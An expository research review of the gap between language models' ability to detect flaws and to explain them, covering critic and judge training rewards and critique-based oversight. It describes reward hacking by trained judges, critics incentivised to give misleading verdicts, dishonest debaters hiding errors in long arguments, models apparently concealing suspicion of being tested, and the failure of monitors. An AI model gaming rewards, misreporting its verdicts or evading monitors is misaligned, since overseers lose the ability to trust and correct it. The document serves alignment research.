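| GPT-5 | 77.5% → 76.0% | 20.5% → 11.7% | 10.3% → 3.4% | 19.6% → 6.9% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 78.4% → 79.9% | 15.7% → 12.5% | 9.4% → 5.1% | 14.5% → 8.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% → 72.5% | 44.8% → 34.9% | 27.4% → 19.3% | 44.8% → 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% → 77.5% | 24.9% → 29.5% | 13.9% → 18.9% | 24.0% → 26.2% |

With extended reasoning, GPT-5 gave better reasons on HelpSteer3 but slightly less accurate verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave better verdicts but worse reasons. This decline is hard to dismiss as noise, since it occurred on all three datasets. Lai and colleagues say that extended reasoning markedly reduces spurious correctness, and do not discuss DeepSeek as an exception.

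GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-thinking are separate models, as are the two versions of Qwen3-4B, so differences in training may account for some of the improvement. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are cleaner comparisons because each can run with or without longer reasoning, but their results changed in opposite directions. One possible but untested explanation for DeepSeek's result is that the model identifies the decisive point in its long reasoning but leaves it out of the shorter judgement that follows.

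The choice of grader may exaggerate the benefit. In the three pairs that improved, spurious correctness fell by 20–43% on HelpSteer3 and by 25–67% on the two datasets where Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons without human comments. Models that reason at length may simply give reasons more like Gemini's.

More reasoning should help most when it can produce evidence that the model lacks, as when a judge redoes a calculation. It cannot recover a fact the model doesn't know, such as the score of an old basketball game. Consistent with this, when Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on factual questions, the accuracy of their answers and the overall accuracy of their verdicts changed little. GPT-5.4 accepted more statements, both true and false, while Gemini 3 became less biased towards accepting them.

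None of these studies directly measures how the CD gap changes with size or reasoning in recent models. Researchers could measure this by giving several sizes of one model family the same flawed and sound answers, with reasoning on and off, and scoring both the verdicts and the critiques. Zhou and colleagues gave every judge the same answers but scored only verdicts. Lai and colleagues also scored reasons, but their references explain why one answer is better than another, and a model can match them without finding every flaw. Researchers could instead check critiques against expert lists of errors, like those in VerifierBench, to see which flaws a model missed. The test would also need enough sound answers to measure false alarms at each size.

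## Can training make models explain the flaws they detect?

Training can improve explanations if the reward depends on them. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a critic that rejects a flawed proof because of an invented error receives the same reward as one that finds the real error. In several experiments, when critics were rewarded only for their verdicts, their verdicts improved but their reasons got worse.

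### Making the reward depend on real flaws

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with invented errors when it trained a model to check proofs. The model, called a verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs in the same way. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the verifier's, the score reward is

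1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

DeepSeek multiplied this by a format reward, which is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Neither factor depends on whether the listed problems exist.

DeepSeek therefore added a third factor. Experts read the verifier's written analyses and rated each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the problems it named were real and justified its score. DeepSeek used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate new analyses. The verifier's reward became

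format reward × score reward × meta-verification rating.

For example, the solution to Tim's streaming problem that ends in $42 deserves a score of 0. A reliable meta-verifier might give the ratings below.

| Verifier's critique | Score given | Reward without meta-verification | Rating | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 prices one subscription instead of two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
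| The discount should cover Netflix too | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 prices one subscription, but this is minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the extra factor, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The verifier apparently learned to give better reasons without getting better at verdicts. But the meta-verifier that gave these ratings had also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly rather than ones that experts would prefer. The average also includes sound proofs, which have no flaws to explain, so it does not show how often the verifier invented flaws in bad proofs.

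### Suspicions that a critic cannot explain

Multiplying the rewards has a possible side effect. Suppose a verifier has good evidence that a proof is flawed, and puts the chance at 80%, but has only a 20% chance of naming the real flaw. If it rejects the proof, its expected reward is

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

If the verifier accepts a proof that has a 20% chance of being sound, it earns the full reward 20% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.20. This is more than it would earn by rejecting the proof, even though the proof is probably flawed. Training could then narrow the gap between verdicts and explanations by teaching the verifier to accept proofs when it correctly suspects a flaw but cannot explain it. DeepSeek's unchanged accuracy suggests that this was not a large problem there, although average accuracy could also stay the same if the verifier missed more flaws but raised fewer false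 alarms.

Partial credit for the verdict removes this incentive. Kong and colleagues trained their own proof verifier with the same marks they used in VerifierBench, where rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason still earns 0.5. In the example above, rejection would now earn

0.8 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.48,

well above the 0.20 for accepting. The drawback is that an invented flaw keeps half of its reward.

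Kong and colleagues trained one version of Intern-S2-Preview-35B with this reward and another with a reward for verdicts alone. They tested both on 94 proofs left out of training.

| Training | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reason | 72.1% | 66.1% |

Both rewards made the verifier stricter, so it also rejected more valid proofs. The percentage of invalid proofs it rejected minus the percentage of valid proofs it rejected was about 28 points before training, 33 with the verdict reward and 38 with the combined reward. Learning to give reasons therefore seems to have improved the verdicts too. But the 4.8-point difference on invalid proofs is fewer than five proofs, and this comparison did not include scores for the explanations.

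### Checking one's own proof

When DeepSeek asked one model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call its proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve a proof after reading the verifier's comments, so it could use criticism that it had not produced itself. Tsui had found a similar pattern in models that corrected a user's errors but not the same errors in their own text.

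To train the generator to assess itself, Shao and colleagues gave it a reward of

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward,

where the self-assessment reward is again the score reward multiplied by the meta-verification rating. The whole sum is zero if the format is wrong. A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof and calls it correct earns nothing. If it admits the failure and accurately describes the flaw, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

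The generator earns a reward for calling its proof flawed only if it can identify the flaw. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that the proof is correct and a 30% chance that it can identify the flaw if there is one. Calling the proof correct has an expected self-assessment reward of 0.40, while calling it flawed has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The generator therefore does better by calling the proof correct, even though the proof is probably wrong by its own estimate.

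The trained generator's ratings still distinguished its better proofs from its worse ones. When it made 32 attempts at each problem on a list proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs it rated highest scored much better with DeepSeek's verifier than its average attempt did.

### Comparing the reason with a reference

Lai and colleagues turned their test for spurious correctness into a reward for training judges to choose between two answers. In their method, R-Align, a judge earns 1 if it picks the right answer and its reason matches the reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. The baseline used the same training data and settings but rewarded every correct verdict. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3.

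| Training | Right verdict | Spurious correctness | Right verdict and matching reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

In the larger model, training on verdicts alone made the verdicts slightly better and the reasons worse on all three datasets. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, spurious correctness (correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons) rose by only one or two points on two datasets and fell by about one on HelpSteer3. R-Align reduced spurious correctness on all three datasets for both models.

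Guessing could account for all the right verdicts that the larger model still gave without a matching reason after R-Align. These made up 22.3% of comparisons, while wrong verdicts made up 23.7%, so lucky guesses would cover them all if they were as common as unlucky ones. After verdict-only training, the figures were 35.4% and 24.5%, which leaves about 11 percentage points that guessing would not explain under the same assumption.

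GPT-OSS-120B graded the reasons during training. When it judged responses in HelpSteer3 itself, 37.9% of its correct verdicts had mismatched reasons, compared with 29.2% for the 14B model it helped to train. A grader with a reference explanation can therefore teach a judge to give better reasons than the grader gives without one. But Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references for both training and testing, so the trained judges may partly have learned which reasons Gemini tends to give. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge could lose its reward for giving a valid reason that the reference omits.

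Wang, Liu and colleagues used reasons from human reviewers instead. They multiplied a reward for the right verdict by the average precision of the judge's list of reasons. To calculate average precision, go down the list and stop at each reason that matches a human point. At each stop, note the share of reasons so far that have matched. Then add these shares and divide by the number of human points. If the reviewers made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the result is

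(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42.

If the first and second reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/2)/4 = 0.50, so the judge scores higher by putting its best reasons first. Invented reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score, because the calculation leaves out everything after the last match.

Rationale consistency, the share of human points that a judge recovers, changed as follows:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
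|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training used HelpSteer3 data, but different reviewers supplied the points for the creative writing test. The gain over the untrained model was 12 points on HelpSteer3 but only 1.4 on creative writing, so much of the improvement may come from learning what HelpSteer3's reviewers usually mention. On creative writing, the combined reward mainly helped by preventing the decline that verdict-only training caused.

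Training also changed how often the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. The share was 17.8% before training, 62.0% after verdict-only training, and 0.05% after training with the combined reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the verdict-only judge often picked a winner first and then praised it, since careful checking takes effort and had little effect on its reward.

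The judge's verdicts improved along with its reasons. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, Qwen3-14B scored 70.0% after verdict-only training and 79.1% with the combined reward. But the reward still has to include the verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

### Judging reasons without a reference

Reference explanations are expensive to collect. *Judging the Justification* introduces DeCert, a method that needs labels for the right verdicts but no references. Other language models check three properties of each explanation:

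- **Soundness:** whether the evidence supports its claims and the conclusions follow from them.
- **Coverage:** how many of the important differences between the two answers it mentions.
- **Decision support:** whether its verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

An explanation's overall score is the cube root of the product of its scores for soundness, coverage and decision support. For example, scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.8 give an overall score of 0.74. If any of the three is zero, so is the overall score.

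DeCert samples eight judgements of each comparison and trains a model to prefer the best to the worst. A correct verdict always ranks above an incorrect one. When all eight verdicts are correct, the ranking depends only on the explanations. The model would learn nothing from these cases if the reward depended only on the verdict, since every judgement would receive the same reward.

The trained judge also gave more of the reasons that human reviewers had given, even though its training included no reasons from human reviewers. Its score on a measure based on average precision rose from 0.206 to 0.262, compared with 0.221 when the researchers left out the pairs in which every verdict was correct. Reasons that did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Generic claims of correctness without evidence fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%.

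The researchers also changed an important fact in one answer in each of 1,000 comparisons. A trained Llama model updated its assessment of that fact 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%. This shows that its explanations respond to the evidence, which a match with a fixed reference cannot show, but it does not show that the stated reason caused the verdict. The method also depends on the models that do the checking. If they overlook an important difference between the answers, an explanation gets no credit for mentioning it.

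### Rewarding critics for the corrections they lead to

Developers can train a critic without judging its explanations by checking whether its critiques help another model revise its work. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, *CTRL*. A critic comments on a program, another model revises it, and running the revised program shows whether the critique helped. The critic first learns to imitate critiques written with access to test results, then learns from the outcomes of the revisions.

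Usefulness and good verdicts can come apart under such a reward, as Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found with mathematics problems. They kept the model that wrote and revised the answers fixed, trained only the critic, and tried three rewards:

| Original answer → revised answer | Reward A: revised answer is right | Reward B: improvement | Reward C: correction |
|---|---|---|---|
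| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With rewards A and B, the critic became too cautious. Its critiques turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but did not fix many more wrong answers. With reward C, its critiques fixed more wrong answers but did not reliably reduce the number of right answers they made wrong. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

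A simple model of the critic's choice shows why. Rewards A and B differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critic cannot change, so they favour the same critiques. Suppose that objecting corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 30% of right ones wrong, while approving leaves every answer unchanged. Under A or B, the critic gains by objecting if the answer is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Under C, making a right answer wrong lowers the reward by only 0.2, so the critic gains by objecting if the answer is more than 17% likely to be wrong.

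The thresholds also depend on the model that revises the answers. If it fixes only 10% of wrong answers after an objection but still spoils 30% of right ones, the threshold under A rises to 75%. The critic then gets a higher reward on average by approving an answer that it thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. A reward for corrections can therefore lead the critic to give a misleading verdict even when it has good evidence of a flaw. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training models to respond to criticism, where rewarding the final answer can increase both helpful and harmful changes.

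Xi and colleagues split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward for a correct verdict on the original answer. In the second, it earned reward A plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Critic's training | Correct verdicts | Right answers after revision |
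|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9% |
| Imitation only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| First stage only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The first stage improved verdicts by 12 points over imitation but raised the accuracy of revised answers by less than two points. CTRL's verdicts were much less accurate than the first-stage critic's, but its critiques were about as useful. Training one ability did little to improve the other, and the critic did best when the reward covered both.

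A critique may lead to a better answer without explaining the flaw in the first one. The critic could solve the problem itself and pass on the answer, or raise a false objection that happens to prompt a better second attempt. Either would earn the same reward as a correct explanation, because nothing checks the stated flaw. Rewarding critics for improved answers therefore gives weaker evidence of good explanations than meta-verification does, although it doesn't require labelled critiques.

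### Planting bugs for critics to find

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train critics in 2024, when it built CriticGPT to review code. McAleese and colleagues needed critiques that people could grade reliably. Contractors often struggled to check obscure claims about a program, or overlooked serious bugs that a critique had also missed. The team's solution was to plant bugs and tell the graders where they were:

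1. A contractor planted and described a subtle bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor ranked three model-written critiques alongside one based on that description, and recorded whether each had caught the bug.
3. The team trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train the critic.

In automatic tests, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs than critics whose training included known bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for. They also estimate that a model would need about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT through size alone.

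But models that caught more real bugs also tended to report more that didn't exist. Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT more cautious, so its claims were more often true, but on naturally occurring bugs it could be less thorough than ChatGPT. The team thought its smaller training budget also made it less thorough. CriticGPT was more accurate and more thorough than a version of ChatGPT with similar training.

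To control the trade-off, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

Suppose one critique comments on one passage and scores 2.0, while another comments on four passages and scores 1.4. A bonus of 0.1 per passage brings the totals to 2.1 and 1.8, so the short critique ranks higher, but a bonus of 0.3 brings them to 2.3 and 2.6, so the long one does. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more invented or trivial bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

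Planted bugs were also more severe on average than the errors that models make naturally, and harder for people to spot. Each came with a description, because the person who planted it knew what it was. The team did not study bugs spread across many lines of a program, which may be hard to locate or explain. With such bugs, a critic seems most likely to detect a problem without being able to describe it.

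### Flaws that no critique names

Training a model to explain flaws requires a way to check the flaws it states. DeepSeek used expert ratings, OpenAI used bugs it had planted, and the researchers who trained judges used reference reasons or other models. Checking a flaw is often easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues reported that models needed fewer examples to learn to review a list of alleged flaws than to learn to find flaws themselves.

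Even with a perfect checker, reinforcement learning can only reward critiques that a model actually writes. If a model has a 1% chance of naming a flaw in each attempt, all eight attempts in a group of eight will miss it 92% of the time, leaving no critique of that flaw to reward. A human-written example can help, as the contractors' bug descriptions did in OpenAI's rankings, but only if a person knows about the flaw. These methods are therefore better suited to flaws that a model sometimes names than to those it never does.

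A flaw that the verifier fails to name can also lead to a wrong label. In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced its human annotators with an automatic procedure. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and meta-verification checked any flaws it reported. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis identified a real flaw, the proof received a score of 1. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them.

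If each analysis has a 5% chance of naming a particular flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it about 4% of the time. At 1%, they will all miss it 53% of the time. If that is the proof's only flaw and it is fatal, the procedure then labels the proof as perfect. A verifier that later names the flaw and scores the proof 0 earns a reward of

1 − |0 − 1| = 0,

so training discourages the correct critique. The risk is greater if analyses by the same model share blind spots. DeepSeek found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which suggests that such cases were uncommon among competition-style proofs. Experts could not provide the same reassurance about flaws that they would miss too.

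## What does the gap mean for oversight that relies on critiques?

If people can judge a model's answers only through written critiques, they will reward a flawed answer whenever the critic cannot state the flaw. Training on those rewards could then favour such flaws. Saunders and colleagues made this argument in 2022, in an appendix passage they labelled highly speculative.

### The training-signal argument

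The argument concerns tasks on which people cannot judge an answer unaided but can check a specific objection to it:

1. A developer rewards answers to which people accept no serious objection.
2. The critic can state some flaws but not others.
3. An answer with a flaw that the critic cannot state therefore earns as much as a sound answer.
4. Training makes highly rewarded answers more common, whether or not they are sound.
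5. The model ends up with answers that look good to people and are not.

Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 answers are sound, 30 have flaws that the critic can state, and 20 have flaws that it can't. If people reject every answer with a valid stated flaw, 70 remain, of which 20 are flawed. The critiques have reduced the share of flawed answers from 50% to 29%, but they give people no valid reason to reject any of the remaining 20.

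Further training makes matters worse only if answers with hidden flaws receive more reward than sound ones. That could easily happen, because a careful answer full of qualifications gives people more to object to than a confident one that glosses over a difficulty. If people mistakenly reject 10% of sound answers but only 5% of those with hidden flaws, and each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to how often people accept it, the flawed answers outnumber the sound ones after 17 rounds.

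### How good does the critic have to be?

Saunders and colleagues distinguish two goals. The weaker is that a model should critique at least as well as it generates, which means a GC gap of zero or more. If a model could learn to write secure code with perfect feedback but cannot explain why an insecure version is worse, people who rely on its critiques will reward both versions equally, and the model may never learn to write the secure one. A critic that meets the weaker goal can justify preferring the best answers the generator can write.

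The stronger goal is a CD gap of zero, meaning that the model can explain what is wrong with every answer it can tell is poor. OpenAI considered this particularly important for supervising models that might try to mislead people or hide information. It also matters even when models aren't deceptive, because a developer can sample many answers and keep the one the discriminator prefers, which gives better output than a single attempt. In the earlier example with G at 50%, D at 65% and C at 60%, the critic comfortably meets the weaker goal, but the discriminator selects better answers than critiques could.

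On summaries, the 2022 models met the weaker goal but not the stronger one. Even the weaker result is provisional, because those generators had only learned to imitate people. The argument is about how well a generator could perform with true labels, which might be much better.

### What critiques add for a human judge

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people find flaws that they would otherwise miss. Contractors wrote two summaries of the same passage, an honest one and one with a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect. In one pair, soldiers came for Yafa's father in the honest summary and for Yafa's mother in the misleading one. Other contractors then listed as many faults as they could find. Some worked alone, and some saw eight model-written critiques, which they could copy, edit or ignore. The person who had planted the flaw checked the results:

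| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The gain of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of valid faults barely changed, though it should have dropped if people had found more faults simply by accepting whatever the model suggested.

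Critiques also changed the labels that a developer would use for training. Without critiques, contractors found something wrong with 54% of the model's own summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques, they found something wrong with 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Much of the increase came from minor complaints, though they also found more major and critical flaws.

Contractors still missed 55% of the planted flaws. The critic may never have named some of these, and contractors may have passed over critiques that named others. Only the first kind of miss would reflect a limit on what the critic can state. Earlier in the project, contractors who saw four critiques listed 1.06 faults per summary, compared with 1.31 for those who saw eight, so some of the useful critiques probably appeared only after several attempts.

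Finding more faults does not necessarily help people judge answers better. In another experiment, people compared answers, and the researchers scored their choices against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise.

These experiments also differ from the situation in the argument because a contractor could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes by reading the passage, with or without critiques. When people can't check an answer this way, they may find it harder to reject a persuasive but false critique. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

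### Critiques as a substitute for direct judgement

In AI safety, debate is a proposal to have models argue over an answer in front of a human judge. In the simplest, two-step version, one model writes an answer, another writes a critique, and the judge accepts the answer unless the critique is valid. The judge never has to assess the answer directly, so the method depends entirely on the critic's ability to put flaws into words.

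Saunders and colleagues simulated this with the pairs of honest and misleading summaries. Their largest model wrote many critiques of each summary, and its own helpfulness score replaced the human judge. They picked the summary whose best critique scored lower as the better one. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but stayed below that of the model's direct verdicts, and it appeared to be levelling off. For this task, training on judgements of critiques would probably work less well than training on people's direct judgements of the summaries.

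A CD gap is only part of the explanation, since a valid quibble can score higher for helpfulness than a serious objection. The test also suited direct verdicts, because contractors' mistakes on summaries were probably mostly occasional carelessness, and a discriminator trained on enough examples can average out random mistakes. If people wrongly approve a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, the discriminator still learns to reject it from the other 80% of the labels. Averaging fails when nearly everybody misses a flaw, as they would with the undiscovered security vulnerability. Critiques have the most to offer in such cases, which the experiment did not cover.

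In recursive reward modelling, a related proposal, people judge answers with a model's help and developers train on those judgements. It doesn't need as good a critic, because a person can read several critiques and ignore the bad ones. The contractors who found 45% of the planted flaws worked roughly this way.

### Training on verdicts that have the wrong reasons

If verdicts are more accurate than critiques, a developer could train on the verdicts alone. Lai and colleagues report that two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were about equally accurate even though RRM-32B gave mismatched reasons much more often.

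Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a copy of Qwen3-8B under the same conditions, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the trained model also kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and general conversation, but with RRM-32B, its average score on those tests collapsed. Lai and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded.

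The reasons had no effect on training, because the rewards depended only on the verdicts. A poor reason still matters because it can be a sign that the judge is responding to the wrong features. A judge that defends the right choice by pointing to its bullet points may have chosen it because of the formatting.

This comparison covers one pair of judges, which differ in size and training as well as in their reasons. Lai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with five other judges, all based on Qwen3. The table compares their results with those for Qwen3-14B. Before this training, Qwen3-8B's average score was 53.9.

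| Judge | Right verdict, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Trained model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

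The two judges with the best reasons produced the two best models. But no judge in the table did harm overall, even those with spurious correctness rates above 44%, so a high rate does not by itself cause a collapse.

Lai and colleagues also calculated how well a judge's scores predict the results of training. Across all their judges, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of comparisons in which the judge gave both the right verdict and a matching reason, and 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. The contrast depends heavily on RRM. For the six judges in the table, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The stricter score still predicts the results better, but six related judges are too few to establish by how much.

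Saunders and colleagues had already asked why explanations are needed if a discriminator looks accurate and there are true labels to test it on. They answer that when the real outcome is expensive or slow to observe, developers will be tempted to rely on convenient substitutes, and will have little idea how the resulting system behaves in new situations. RRM-32B fits this concern, since its accuracy on standard tests did not predict the collapse.

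### Using verdicts as alarms

Even when a verdict isn't used as a reward, people can use it to choose what to review, then decide for themselves whether anything is wrong. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses verdicts this way to detect misuse of its models. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. It replies with a verdict, the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

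Harmful requests differ from flaws in answers, but the same arithmetic applies to alarms for both. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a serious flaw and an alarm performs as well as this one. Among a million answers, it flags 780 of the 1,000 flawed ones and 9,990 sound ones, so only 7% of its warnings are correct. If each warning comes with a specific critique, a reviewer can dismiss most of the false ones quickly. Without critiques, the reviewer has to search nearly 11,000 answers for flaws that may not exist.

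Unexplained warnings are therefore most practical where they are rare or where a wrong answer would do serious harm. They also help little with the hardest cases. If a reviewer cannot find the flaw even after a warning, the developer must either discard the answer because of the warning alone or accept it despite the warning. Routinely discarding such answers is a form of selection, so if the developer trains on the remaining answers, the model's verdicts become a training signal, and nobody can inspect what those verdicts are based on.

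### Searching harder for a flaw that someone can check

People do not have to find flaws themselves if they can check the ones a critic proposes. Shao and colleagues rely on this when they use meta-verification in training. They also treat many failed attempts to find a flaw in a proof as evidence that the proof is valid. In their most intensive search, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks. For problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

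More checks help only with flaws that the critic has some chance of naming. In a hypothetical set of 100 proofs, 50 are sound, 25 have a flaw that the critic has a 5% chance of naming on each check, and 25 have a flaw that it will never name. After 64 independent checks of each proof, about one of the nameable flaws has still not been named. Of the proofs that pass, 34% are flawed, and a million more checks would only lower that to 33%.

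Checking an objection can also be as hard as judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. An objection to it may raise a complex economic question, which may in turn depend on climate predictions.

### When no checkable critique exists

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not address problems a model cannot put into words, and that these may be a core difficulty of alignment. They refer to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. In its central example, a camera films a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so the picture does not change. The model may have had to represent the theft to predict the picture correctly, but people watching the screen still see a diamond.

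"The diamond is gone" is a clear critique, but nobody can confirm it from the camera's picture. People could train the model to answer questions about the diamond, but it might learn either to report what its internal states indicate or to predict what a person watching the screen would believe. Both strategies give the same answers when people's labels are right, but predicting people's beliefs earns a higher reward when the picture is misleading. A critic that learns from people's reactions has the same incentive because it is rewarded for objections that people accept.

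*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a different obstacle, which appeared in experiments on debate. A dishonest debater can hide an error in a long argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater may know for other reasons that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step. If one of 200 steps is wrong and nothing indicates which, an objection to any particular step has a 0.5% chance of being right. The dishonest debater thus deliberately creates a gap between knowing that the argument is wrong and knowing where, and a judge who accepts every argument without a proven error will accept this one. Rejecting all long arguments would not solve the problem, because many true conclusions need them.

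One response is to stop requiring the honest debater to name the faulty step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose that one model break its claim into smaller claims while the other assigns each a probability. If each of 200 independent steps has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%, so the judge has reason to distrust the argument even if no one has found a specific flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent under certain stability assumptions, which roughly mean that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A true claim supported only by a long and fragile argument may therefore lose.

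Another reply is that oversight does not require a model to explain all the information it has. Saunders and colleagues point out that to close the CD gap, a model would only need to explain why its poor answers are poor. This makes little difference in the vault example, because the unverifiable fact is what makes the answer wrong. But for a summary or a program, a model may have much information that it cannot express and that does not affect whether the answer is sound.

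Researchers can estimate how many flaws this kind of oversight misses by having experts, or people with more time, decide which answers are flawed, and then having less knowledgeable people judge the same answers with a critic's help. Saunders and colleagues suggest this as a way to study the gap when the truth is in doubt. The flaws that only the experts catch would show where critiques fail, but the method cannot reveal flaws that the experts also miss.

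### Translating activations into text

If a critic does not state a flaw, researchers can look for it in the critic's activations. Probes can indicate that something is wrong but do not describe it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that produces descriptions. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

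‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The reconstruction substitutes for a direct check of the description, which nobody can do because, as Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

The descriptions have helped researchers find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The method also revealed cases where the model apparently suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it.

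But the descriptions include invented details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Invented details are a problem for critiques, because a critique is useful only if its details are right.

A good reconstruction can also leave out the fact that matters. The trained systems captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations, so a weak signal about a single faulty step could be in the part they missed. It could also account for so little of the variation that the reconstruction would barely improve if the verbaliser mentioned it.

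Interest in such methods is growing because models' written output reveals less than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites this trend as a reason for Anthropic to develop monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

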